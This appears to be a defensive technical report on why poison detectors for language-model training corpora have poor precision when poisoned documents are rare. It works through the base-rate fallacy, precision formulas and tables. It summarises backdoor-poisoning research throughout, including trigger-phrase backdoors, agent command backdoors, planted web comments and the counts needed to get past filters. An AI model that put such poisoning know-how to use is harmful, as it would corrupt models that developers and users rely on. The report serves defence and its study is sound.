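# Precision and false positives when one training document in a million is poisoned

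## What a poison detector does and why rarity matters

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker puts documents where a developer is likely to collect them, and the model that trains on them learns a behaviour the developer does not want. A document planted for this purpose is called a poisoned document, or a poison. Any document that nobody planted to change a model counts as legitimate, even if it is spam, a badly translated manual or a page of nonsense verse.

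One defence is to search the data for poisons before training. How well the search works depends on the detector and, more than people often expect, on how rare the poisons are.

### From web crawl to training corpus

A large language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text usually comes from the public web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the team built its corpus. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were very short or very long, full of symbols, repetitive or stuffed with spam phrases, and then everything that a language classifier did not recognise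 as English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and a last pass over repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Another classifier scored each of these for quality, and the team used the scores and the documents' topics to choose what to train on. The final mix, which also contained academic papers and code, had 3.87 billion distinct documents.

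People can read only a tiny part of a collection that size, and almost anyone can add to the web it comes from. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that an ordinary blog post may end up in a model's training data, and that an attacker can use this to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger occurs, typically a particular phrase in the user's prompt. As a harmless example, a model might answer every question normally until the prompt contains a certain made-up word, then write gibberish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant this behaviour in experimental models of up to 13 billion parameters. They note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves as it should whenever the trigger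 is absent. The defences they want researchers to explore include filtering the data before training and looking for backdoors in the finished model.

Developers already filter crawled web text before training on it, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that these filters remove poisoned and clean text at similar rates. The study ran poison collections from published attacks, each with a clean counterpart, through the same filters and curation pipelines. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. The study also applied a quality classifier from an existing web corpus to text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted material for AI crawlers. The classifier rated 42.6% of that text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Well-formed writing can still be poisoned, so a developer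 who wants to find poisons needs a detector designed to do so.

### From score to flag

In this report, a detector is a procedure that gives each document a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. The developer then decides whether to delete a flagged document, have someone read it, or give it less weight in training.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) contains a simple example for a smaller setting, the collection of texts that a model looks things up in when it answers a question. The scores are based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The designer scores a set of clean texts and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, one in a hundred of these clean texts scores above the threshold. In effect, the designer chooses the rate of false alarms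 first and finds out afterwards how many poisoned texts the threshold catches.

Those two quantities move together because some legitimate documents look odd and some poisons look ordinary, so their scores overlap. Lowering the threshold flags poisons that had scored just under it, along with legitimate documents that had the same scores. The detector can avoid all misses by flagging the whole corpus, or all false alarms by flagging nothing. A better detector can catch more poisons with the same number of false alarms, but lowering the threshold of any one detector never reduces its false alarms.

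Each document ends up as one of four outcomes:

- a true positive, which is a poison that the detector flags;
- a false negative, which is a poison that it misses;
- a false positive, which is a legitimate document that it flags;
- a true negative, which is a legitimate document that it lets through.

A missed poison normally stays in the training data and is then called a surviving poison. Prevalence is the share of the corpus that is poisoned. Very small shares are easier to express in parts per million (ppm), where 1 ppm is one document in a million. Recall is the share of poisons that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisons.

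Recall depends only on how the detector classifies poisons, and the false-positive rate depends only on how it classifies legitimate documents. Precision depends on both, so it also depends on how many of each the corpus contains. Suppose a detector with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% runs on two toy corpora of 10,000 documents, one with 100 poisons and the other with a single poison.

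| | 100 poisons in 10,000 | 1 poison in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 99 | 0.99 |
| False negatives | 1 | 0.01 |
| False positives | 99 | 99.99 |
| True negatives | 9,801 | 9,899.01 |
| Recall | 99% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 50% | about 1% |

The fractions are averages over many similar corpora, since in any single one the detector either catches the lone poison or misses it. With 100 poisons, a flag is as likely to be right as wrong. With one poison, the detector still flags about 100 legitimate documents, but at most one poison. The detector has not become worse. A flag is less likely to be right because there are fewer poisons to catch, while the number of false positives stays about the same.

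The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 99% over 1%, or 99. A flag multiplies the odds that a document is poisoned by this ratio. In the first corpus, the odds before a flag are 1 to 99, so a flag makes them even. In the second, they are 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 101.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. It is 99% in both columns, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99% on the second corpus. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure for security work because it gives the huge number of worthless true negatives the same weight as the few attacks. Test sets can also mislead, because researchers often fill them with far more attacks than occur in practice. Erbacher cites one in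 which attacks made up 40% of the cases. On a test set where half the documents were poisoned, the toy detector would have a precision of 99%.

### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the quality of the test alone, without asking how common the condition is (its base rate, or prevalence). *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's 1980 work for the fallacy, but Axelsson (1999) first stated it fully in computer security, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in 2000. Axelsson credits the idea to Robert Matthews, who had made related arguments about forecasts of rain and earthquakes.

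Both versions open with a medical test whose numbers happen to match those of the toy corpus with one poison. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then turns to intrusion detection, meaning software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The example is an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users, and one security officer who probably has other duties. Such a site might log 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffer two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. So 20 records in a million are intrusive, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

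The calculation is easiest to follow in groups of ten records, which Axelsson calls events. Two of the 100,000 events each day are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate (also called a false-positive rate) of 1 in 100,000 produces two true alarms and one false alarm a day, so 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure is still about 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which may sound low, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% of alarms are true.

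Missing nearly a third of the intrusions lowers precision by eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in the false-alarm rate reduces it to almost nothing. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks, "contrary to what has previously been thought", as the first version of the paper put it. The target for this site is therefore a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events. In the published test results that the longer paper examined, several detectors had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Detectors that matched known attack patterns sometimes came close to the target, while those that flagged anything unusual did worst.

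Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate was an assumption, and a different one would change the target false-alarm rate. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fall short unless intrusions were many times more common. A more serious difference from corpus filtering is the effect of false alarms. Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore them, and cited studies of industrial plants suggesting that operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. In corpus filtering, a program can delete flagged documents without anyone looking at them, so the harm from poor precision is instead that the model never sees the legitimate text that was wrongly flagged.

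Two decades of further work did not remove the problem. In 2022, Erbacher found that false-alarm rates had improved at most tenfold, while the volume of data had grown by more than that. In Erbacher's example, an organisation receives 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.37% of the packets, producing about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst can check twelve alarms an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

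Rarity also lowers the precision of detectors for AI systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined software that watches AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control of them. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, but precision does. When 2% of runs were attacks, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its calculated precision was 0.4%.

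In the same study, with prevalence still at 2%, the detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were plain ones and 3.9% if all of them were hard cases. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the mix of harmless material. In a training corpus, the rate within one kind of legitimate document, such as one language or format, is a group false-positive rate, and the overall rate is the average of these rates weighted by group size. The toy detector's rate stays at 1% across corpora only because we assume that they contain the same mix of legitimate documents.

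Security researchers know about the base-rate fallacy, but it still appears in published work. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found the fallacy in 10% of them. More than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable. The review recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that precision is also misleading if attacks make up a larger share of the test set than they do in practice.

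### The running example

All the calculations below use a corpus of one billion documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned and 999,999,000 are legitimate, so the prevalence of poison is 1 ppm. Poisoned documents are a hundred times rarer here than in the toy corpus with a single poison, and twenty times rarer than intrusive records at Axelsson's imaginary site.

Both numbers are round assumptions. One billion documents is about a quarter of the final training mix in *Olmo 3*, so the size is realistic for a modern corpus. The 1,000 poisons are four times the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The number of poisons is much harder to check against real corpora than the number of documents, because a developer can't count poisons without first finding them.

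## Estimate how many poisoned documents a corpus may hold

A developer who can't count the poisoned documents in a corpus has to estimate their number indirectly. Experiments show how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to teach a model a given behaviour. Studies of the web show how likely a planted text is to reach a training corpus, and how many planted texts have been found from sources researchers already know. This evidence gives a range of plausible values to use in calculations, but not the prevalence in a particular corpus.

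### How many poisons a backdoor needs

Prevalences around 1 ppm follow from the experiments of Souly and colleagues, who trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well. The two smaller models were also trained on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

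The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor. The team gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but 100 were too few for the backdoor to work. The 250 documents worked even on the 13-billion-parameter models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones.

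In a second experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

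But 250 is not enough for every behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in how an AI agent uses software tools, each by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data again made little difference, as some runs failed with poisons making up as much as 49% of the data.

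Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used pretraining to try to plant a harder behaviour, a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They then put the models through clean post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant or agent. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked at any of the three model sizes they tried. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With 50,000, it worked on 21% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but on less than 1% in a smaller model and in a larger one. These were single runs, and the models trained on datasets of different sizes, so the results can't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for this behaviour.

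Part of the gap may come from the timing of the tests. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining and did not show that it survives post-training. It is safest to treat 250 as the smallest number of poisoned documents known to work for a simple behaviour. A real corpus could hold none, or it could hold more than 250 because attackers may plant more than they need or several may act independently.

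### Shares of tokens and shares of documents

Papers on poisoning often report the share of poisoned tokens. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens, or 1.6 ppm. For the smallest model, which was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%, or 35 ppm.

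A detector that flags whole documents needs the share of documents instead. The two are related as follows:

share of documents = share of tokens × (average tokens per document ÷ average tokens per poison)

If documents in the corpus average 1,000 tokens, its 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents are 0.96 ppm of them. The 1,000-token average is a round assumption, and real corpora differ. The poisoned documents make up a higher share of tokens, 1.6 ppm, because they are longer than the average document.

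Short poisons have the opposite effect. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, 2,500 poisons made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 200 tokens each. If the corpus of 260 million documents held 250 poisons of that length, they would still be 0.96 ppm of the documents but only about 0.2 ppm of the tokens. Anyone who uses a paper's poisoning rate as a prevalence should therefore check whether it is a share of documents or of tokens.

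### The same 250 poisons in a larger corpus

If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, their prevalence falls as the corpus grows. It is about 1 ppm in a corpus of 260 million documents and 0.25 ppm in a corpus of a billion. In the 3.87 billion documents of Olmo 3's final mix, it would be 0.065 ppm, or one in about 15 million. In ten billion documents, it would be 0.025 ppm.

As a corpus grows, the same 250 poisoned documents may still be enough for an attack, but the developer has to search through many more legitimate documents to find them. A detector with a fixed false-positive rate therefore flags more legitimate documents.

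At 1,000 tokens per document, a mix the size of Olmo 3's would have nearly 4 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used. The number of poisoned documents needed for an attack hardly changed between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, but it may not stay constant in larger datasets. Even if it rose fourfold, to 1,000, prevalence in a corpus of 3.87 billion documents would be only 0.26 ppm.

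### How many planted texts would reach a corpus

An attacker also has to get poisons past the collection and filtering of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a text posted in a page's public comment section would end up in training data. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with short texts of their own, and processed the pages with tools from Olmo 3's data pipeline. They estimated three probabilities:

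- 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages had a comment section that the researchers could recognise.
- 71.9% of the planted comments were still there after software had reduced the page to its main text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the rule-based, language and quality filters.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or about 0.13%. The paper's results section also gives 0.13%, but its introduction gives 0.15%. For 250 poisons to survive, an attacker would need about 186,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.00134), or about 167,000 at the 0.15% rate.

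An attempt here means trying a random page from the crawl, and nearly all attempts fail because the page has no comment section. Only about 6,300 of the 186,000 attempts would involve posting anything. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often than pages with planted text, at 7.2%, so the planted text is not the main reason the filters remove pages.

The estimate could be too high, because the calculation assumes that every comment appears on the page and stays there. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that websites may have protections against automated posting that don't show in an archived page. They also tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters could let through more or less.

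The 0.13% survival rate and the figure of 250 also come from documents of very different lengths. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisons behind the figure of 250 averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments are enough. Graf and colleagues trained models on this kind of text to make them prefer one brand to another. The lowest dose they tried was 0.001% of tokens, which is on the order of 10,000 comments for their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters. That dose raised the model's preference for the chosen brand by 11 percentage points, but by only 2 after fine-tuning. At the estimated survival rate, an attacker would need over 7 million attempts for 10,000 comments to survive.

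A page with a planted comment counts as one poisoned document here, even if nearly all its text is legitimate, because the detector gives the whole page a single score. The 0.13% figure is the success rate of attempts and does not measure how many people have tried, so it should not be used as a prevalence.

### What researchers have found in real corpora

Some planted material has already reached public web archives. *Anti-AI in the Wild* looked for the output of tools that people use against AI crawlers. It gathered 173 candidate web addresses, mostly from Reddit discussions, and kept the eight that people had publicly described as serving generated content. It then checked the pages that Common Crawl had archived from these eight addresses and found tool output from three of them, totaling 564 distinct documents across the six monthly releases from January to June 2026.

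Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.19 billion pages in the April release, and its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion in the June release. Six releases of that size contain about 13 billion pages, many of them repeated from month to month. The 564 documents are about 0.04 ppm of that total.

Most of these documents may not be poisons in the strict sense. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, whose errors are deliberate. The other 550 came from two tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Tarpits mainly waste a crawler's time and bandwidth, and it is not always clear whether their operators also want to change a model. If we count only the 14 Poison Fountain documents, the share falls to about 0.001 ppm.

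The researchers also searched FineWeb, a public training corpus made from filtered Common Crawl pages. Among more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two monthly crawls, they found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes, or about 0.002 ppm. The original crawls had captured 36 pages from the same maze. In the study's test of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% of archived maze pages passed, so about one of the 36 would be expected to remain.

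These counts cover only sources that the researchers knew about and could verify. The total number of poisons could be much higher, since an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has every reason not to disclose the source. Common Crawl also held 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another tarpit. The researchers left these out of their main count because nobody had disclosed the sites in the Reddit posts they examined. Including them would have raised the total from 564 to 4,917.

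Poison Fountain generates a new text for each request, so searching a corpus for copies of its known output won't show how many poisoned documents the corpus holds. The researchers could not trace the text by its content and had to rely on crawl records. Counting a detector's flags across the whole corpus doesn't work either, because false positives would far outnumber the poisoned documents at such a low prevalence.

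### When the share matters more than the number

Earlier research assumed that poisoned data was much more common. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied a hypothetical attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training tokens. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. They argued that 0.1% was realistic by citing an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text shortly before it is archived. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for an earlier Olmo model, so the attacker could alter about 0.28% of that data (the paper gives 0.27%).

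The same reasoning gives a much smaller figure for a newer corpus. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's training data, according to Graf and colleagues. If an attacker altered 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents, prevalence would be about 44 ppm.

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not tell whether the share or the number of poisons mattered. Their results are compatible with a fixed number being enough. The gibberish backdoor still clearly worked when 0.001% of the tokens, or 1 million, were poisoned. Souly and colleagues later needed 420,000 tokens for a similar backdoor. The two amounts are fairly close, although a poisoning rate of 0.1% and a count of 250 documents sound like very different threats.

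The share does matter if an attacker wants to make a model generally worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared models trained on partly corrupted data with otherwise identical clean ones. The corruption raised perplexity on clean text by roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker would therefore need roughly twice as much poison to do the same damage to a similar model trained on twice as much data. These experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor research has.

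Some fine-tuning attacks also depend on the share of examples that are poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden liking for a person, country or religion in models. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, a share of 40% in both cases.

At a prevalence of 40%, or 400,000 ppm, the toy detector from the first section would have a precision of about 98.5%, but a detector that good is hard to build. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell clean data from four kinds of poison, and it was right only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. A developer who filters fine-tuning data against this attack should worry more about whether the detector can identify poisons at all than about false positives caused by their rarity.

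### A range of prevalences to calculate with

The prevalence to assume depends on the attack the developer wants to stop. For a single simple backdoor in a corpus of several billion documents, it is probably below 0.1 ppm. A detector with poor precision at the running example's 1 ppm will therefore have even lower precision against such a backdoor. For behaviours that take tens of thousands of poisoned documents to produce, 1 ppm is too low.

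There is too little evidence to assign probabilities to these values, so it is better to repeat a calculation with several of them than to rely on one. The table gives each prevalence as a share of documents and as the number of poisoned documents in a corpus of one billion.

| Prevalence | Poisons per billion documents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 ppm | 2 | The only poison is material like the one known tarpit page in FineWeb |
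| 0.04 ppm | 40 | Poisons are as common as the 564 known tool outputs in six Common Crawl releases, with tarpit pages counted as poisons |
| 0.065 ppm | 65 | One attacker has placed 250 poisons in a corpus of 3.87 billion documents |
| 0.25 ppm | 250 | One attacker has placed 250 poisons in a corpus of one billion documents |
| 1 ppm | 1,000 | Four attackers have each placed 250 poisons, or one has placed 1,000, in a corpus of one billion documents (the running example) |
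| 44 ppm | 44,000 | An attacker has altered 6.5% of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents |
| 50 ppm | 50,000 | One attacker has placed 50,000 poisons to plant a harder behaviour, in a corpus of one billion documents |
| 1,000 ppm | 1,000,000 | An attacker controls 0.1% of the corpus, as in earlier research, and poisons are about as long as other documents |

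## Calculate precision and the number of legitimate documents flagged

The detector's recall and false-positive rate determine its precision at each prevalence in the table above. The number of legitimate documents flagged hardly depends on prevalence.

### The precision formula

*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes working with whole numbers instead of percentages as a known remedy for the base-rate fallacy. Counting documents is also the easiest way to derive the formula for precision. Let N be the number of documents in the corpus, π the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, with the last three written as fractions.

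1. The corpus holds πN poisons and (1 − π)N legitimate documents.
2. The detector flags a share r of the poisons, or πrN documents.
3. It also flags a share f of the legitimate documents, or (1 − π)fN documents.
4. Precision is the number of flagged poisons divided by the number of all flagged documents. N appears in every term, so it cancels out.

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

This formula is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag, and it works for any search for something rare. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for finding web text in uncommon languages.

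In the running example, π is 0.000001. With a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the billion documents divide as follows:

| | Poisons | Legitimate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,999,990 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,999,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |

The detector flags 10,000,980 documents, of which 990 are poisons. Its precision is therefore 0.0099%, or roughly one correct flag in 10,000. If the developer deletes every flagged document, this removes 99% of the poisons and 1% of the legitimate documents. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, that 1% is about 10 billion tokens.

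Nearly all flagged documents are legitimate, but the detector does separate poisoned documents from others. Of the roughly 990 million documents it lets through, 10 are poisoned, so removing the flagged documents reduces prevalence from 1 ppm to about 0.01 ppm.

### The odds form

The same result is quicker to work out with odds. Flagged poisons and flagged legitimate documents are in the ratio πr to (1 − π)f, which splits into two factors:

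odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

π ÷ (1 − π) gives the odds before a flag, and r ÷ f is the likelihood ratio. In the running example, the odds before a flag are 1 to 999,999 and the likelihood ratio is 99, so the odds after a flag are 1 to 10,101.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) rearranges the precision formula to show that, at a given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of the false-positive rate f to the recall r. A detector with 49.5% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate is therefore as precise as one with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, but it misses many more poisoned documents and flags half as many legitimate ones.

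For a flagged document to have an even chance of being poisoned, the flag's likelihood ratio must be about a million, because the odds before the flag are 1 to 999,999. Medical tests need a much lower ratio, partly because the conditions they test for are much more common. According to *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease*, doctors consider a test good if its likelihood ratio is above 10. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye doctors, puts the prevalence of one form of glaucoma at about 2.5% among people over 40 in southern India. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability of disease from 2.5% to about 20%. At 1 ppm, a flag with the same ratio would raise the probability that a document is poisoned to only one in 100,000.

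### The false-positive rate that a wanted precision requires

Because recall can't exceed 100%, a likelihood ratio of a million requires a false-positive rate of one in a million or lower. For any wanted precision P, solving the formula for f gives the highest false-positive rate that the detector can have:

f = r × π ÷ (1 − π) × (1 − P) ÷ P

Counting documents in the running example gives the same answers. At 99% recall, the detector flags 990 poisoned documents, and the precision we want determines how many legitimate documents it can also flag.

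- For 50% precision, it may flag 990 legitimate documents, a false-positive rate of about 1 in a million.
- For 90% precision, it may flag 110, or about 1.1 in ten million.
- For 99% precision, it may flag 10, or about 1 in a hundred million.

A rate of 1% is about 10,000 times too high for 50% precision and a million times too high for 99%.

The false-positive rate required for a given precision falls in proportion to prevalence. For a single attacker in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's final mix, prevalence is 0.065 ppm, and 50% precision requires a rate of about one in 15 million.

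### Precision at different prevalences

The next table covers a corpus of one billion documents and a detector with 99% recall. The three prevalences correspond to 10, 1,000 and 100,000 poisoned documents. Each cell gives the precision, followed by the number of legitimate documents flagged.

| False-positive rate | 0.01 ppm | 1 ppm | 100 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000099%; 10 million | 0.0099%; 10 million | 0.98%; 10 million |
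| 0.1% | 0.00099%; 1 million | 0.099%; 1 million | 9.0%; 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099%; 100,000 | 0.98%; 100,000 | 50%; 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.099%; 10,000 | 9.0%; 10,000 | 91%; 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.98%; 1,000 | 50%; 1,000 | 99%; 1,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 9.0%; 100 | 91%; 100 | 99.9%; 100 |
| 1 in a hundred million | 50%; 10 | 99%; 10 | 99.99%; 10 |

Precision is about 50% when the false-positive rate equals the prevalence, because the detector then flags about as many legitimate documents as poisoned ones. While precision is low, a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate raises it almost tenfold, but the gain shrinks once most flagged documents are poisoned. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that precision tends to zero as prevalence falls if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

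The number of legitimate documents flagged is practically the same across each row because the detector wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f of the corpus, and 1 − π is almost exactly 1 at these prevalences. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the share is 0.9999% at 100 ppm and 0.999999% at 1 ppm. A developer whose estimate of prevalence is wrong by a factor of 10,000 can therefore still predict how many legitimate documents the filter would flag, although their estimate of its precision would be useless.

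In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's final mix, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 38.7 million legitimate documents. If the corpus contained only 250 poisoned documents, all from one attacker, about one in 156,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Better recall does little for precision. Raising recall from 99% to 100% in the running example would catch the last ten poisons but only raise precision from 0.0099% to 0.0100%. Axelsson saw the same pattern in intrusion detection, but lower recall can matter more here. Halving recall to 49.5% also halves precision when the false-positive rate is 1%, but only lowers it from 99% to 98% when the rate is one in a hundred million. A detector with 99% recall can gain at most one percentage point of recall, while its false-positive rate could still fall by several orders of magnitude.

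### Why accuracy says nothing here

In the running example, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9999% accurate, while the one with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is only 99% accurate.

Even an excellent detector can be less accurate than one that flags nothing. In a billion documents, a detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a million makes about 1,010 mistakes (10 missed poisons and 1,000 false positives), while one that flags nothing makes 1,000, all of them missed poisons. A detector is more accurate than one that flags nothing only if it flags more poisons than legitimate documents, which means its precision is above 50%.

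Researchers still use accuracy to evaluate classifiers for rare events. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) cites a review of 517 papers on data with rare classes, 201 of which used accuracy. Brabec and Machlica also came across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the common class.

### Why a balanced test set says little about precision

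On a balanced test set, where half the documents are poisoned, precision is nearly the same whether a detector's false-positive rate is poor or excellent. At 99% recall, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99%, and one with a rate of one in a million has a precision of about 99.9999%. In the running example, where one document in a million is poisoned, the same detectors have precisions of 0.0099% and about 50%.

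*Prevalence Determines Precision* measured how badly precision can transfer from one collection to another. The detector in this study searched the prices of stock-market futures for sudden moves that might mark US economic announcements, and official records showed which detections were real. The study ran it on three sets of candidate dates:

- On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all candidates were real, so precision was 100%.
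- On the first Fridays of each month, when jobs figures usually come out, 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, the search window for inflation figures, 10.5% of candidates were real and precision was 18.3%.

The formula predicted a precision of 17.7% on the third set, using the recall measured on that same set. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%. The detector's false-positive rate was about 36%, but this was barely visible in the first two results because those sets contained so few false candidates.

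F1, a common summary score, has the same weakness because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 99% on a balanced test set and 0.02% in the running example. F1 can also rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a second detector has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a million. Its F1 on the balanced set is 89%, lower than the first detector's. In the running example, it flags 800 poisons and about 1,000 legitimate documents, and its F1 is 57%. Brabec and colleagues show that such reversals can happen with both F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. They recommend plotting these scores against prevalence instead of reporting them for a single test set.

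### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. A balanced test set does not inflate AUROC, but AUROC averages over thresholds that a developer filtering a large corpus would never choose.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that AUROC equals one minus the average false-positive rate across thresholds set at each poisoned document's score. An AUROC of 0.999 therefore means an average false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the running example, about a million legitimate documents would score higher than a poisoned one, on average.

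Because AUROC is an average, a detector with a higher AUROC can still do worse at the highest scores. Suppose one detector gives all 1,000 poisons the same score, and 0.1% of legitimate documents score higher. Its AUROC is 0.999, but its precision can't exceed 0.1% at any threshold that catches a poison. A second detector scores half of the poisons above every legitimate document and the other half no better than chance. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but with a suitable threshold it flags 500 poisons and no legitimate documents.

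Brabec and Machlica point out that if a system can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 10,000, 99.99% of the area under the curve is irrelevant. With a limit of one in a million, 99.9999% is irrelevant. They suggest calculating the area only over the useful range, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends the same.

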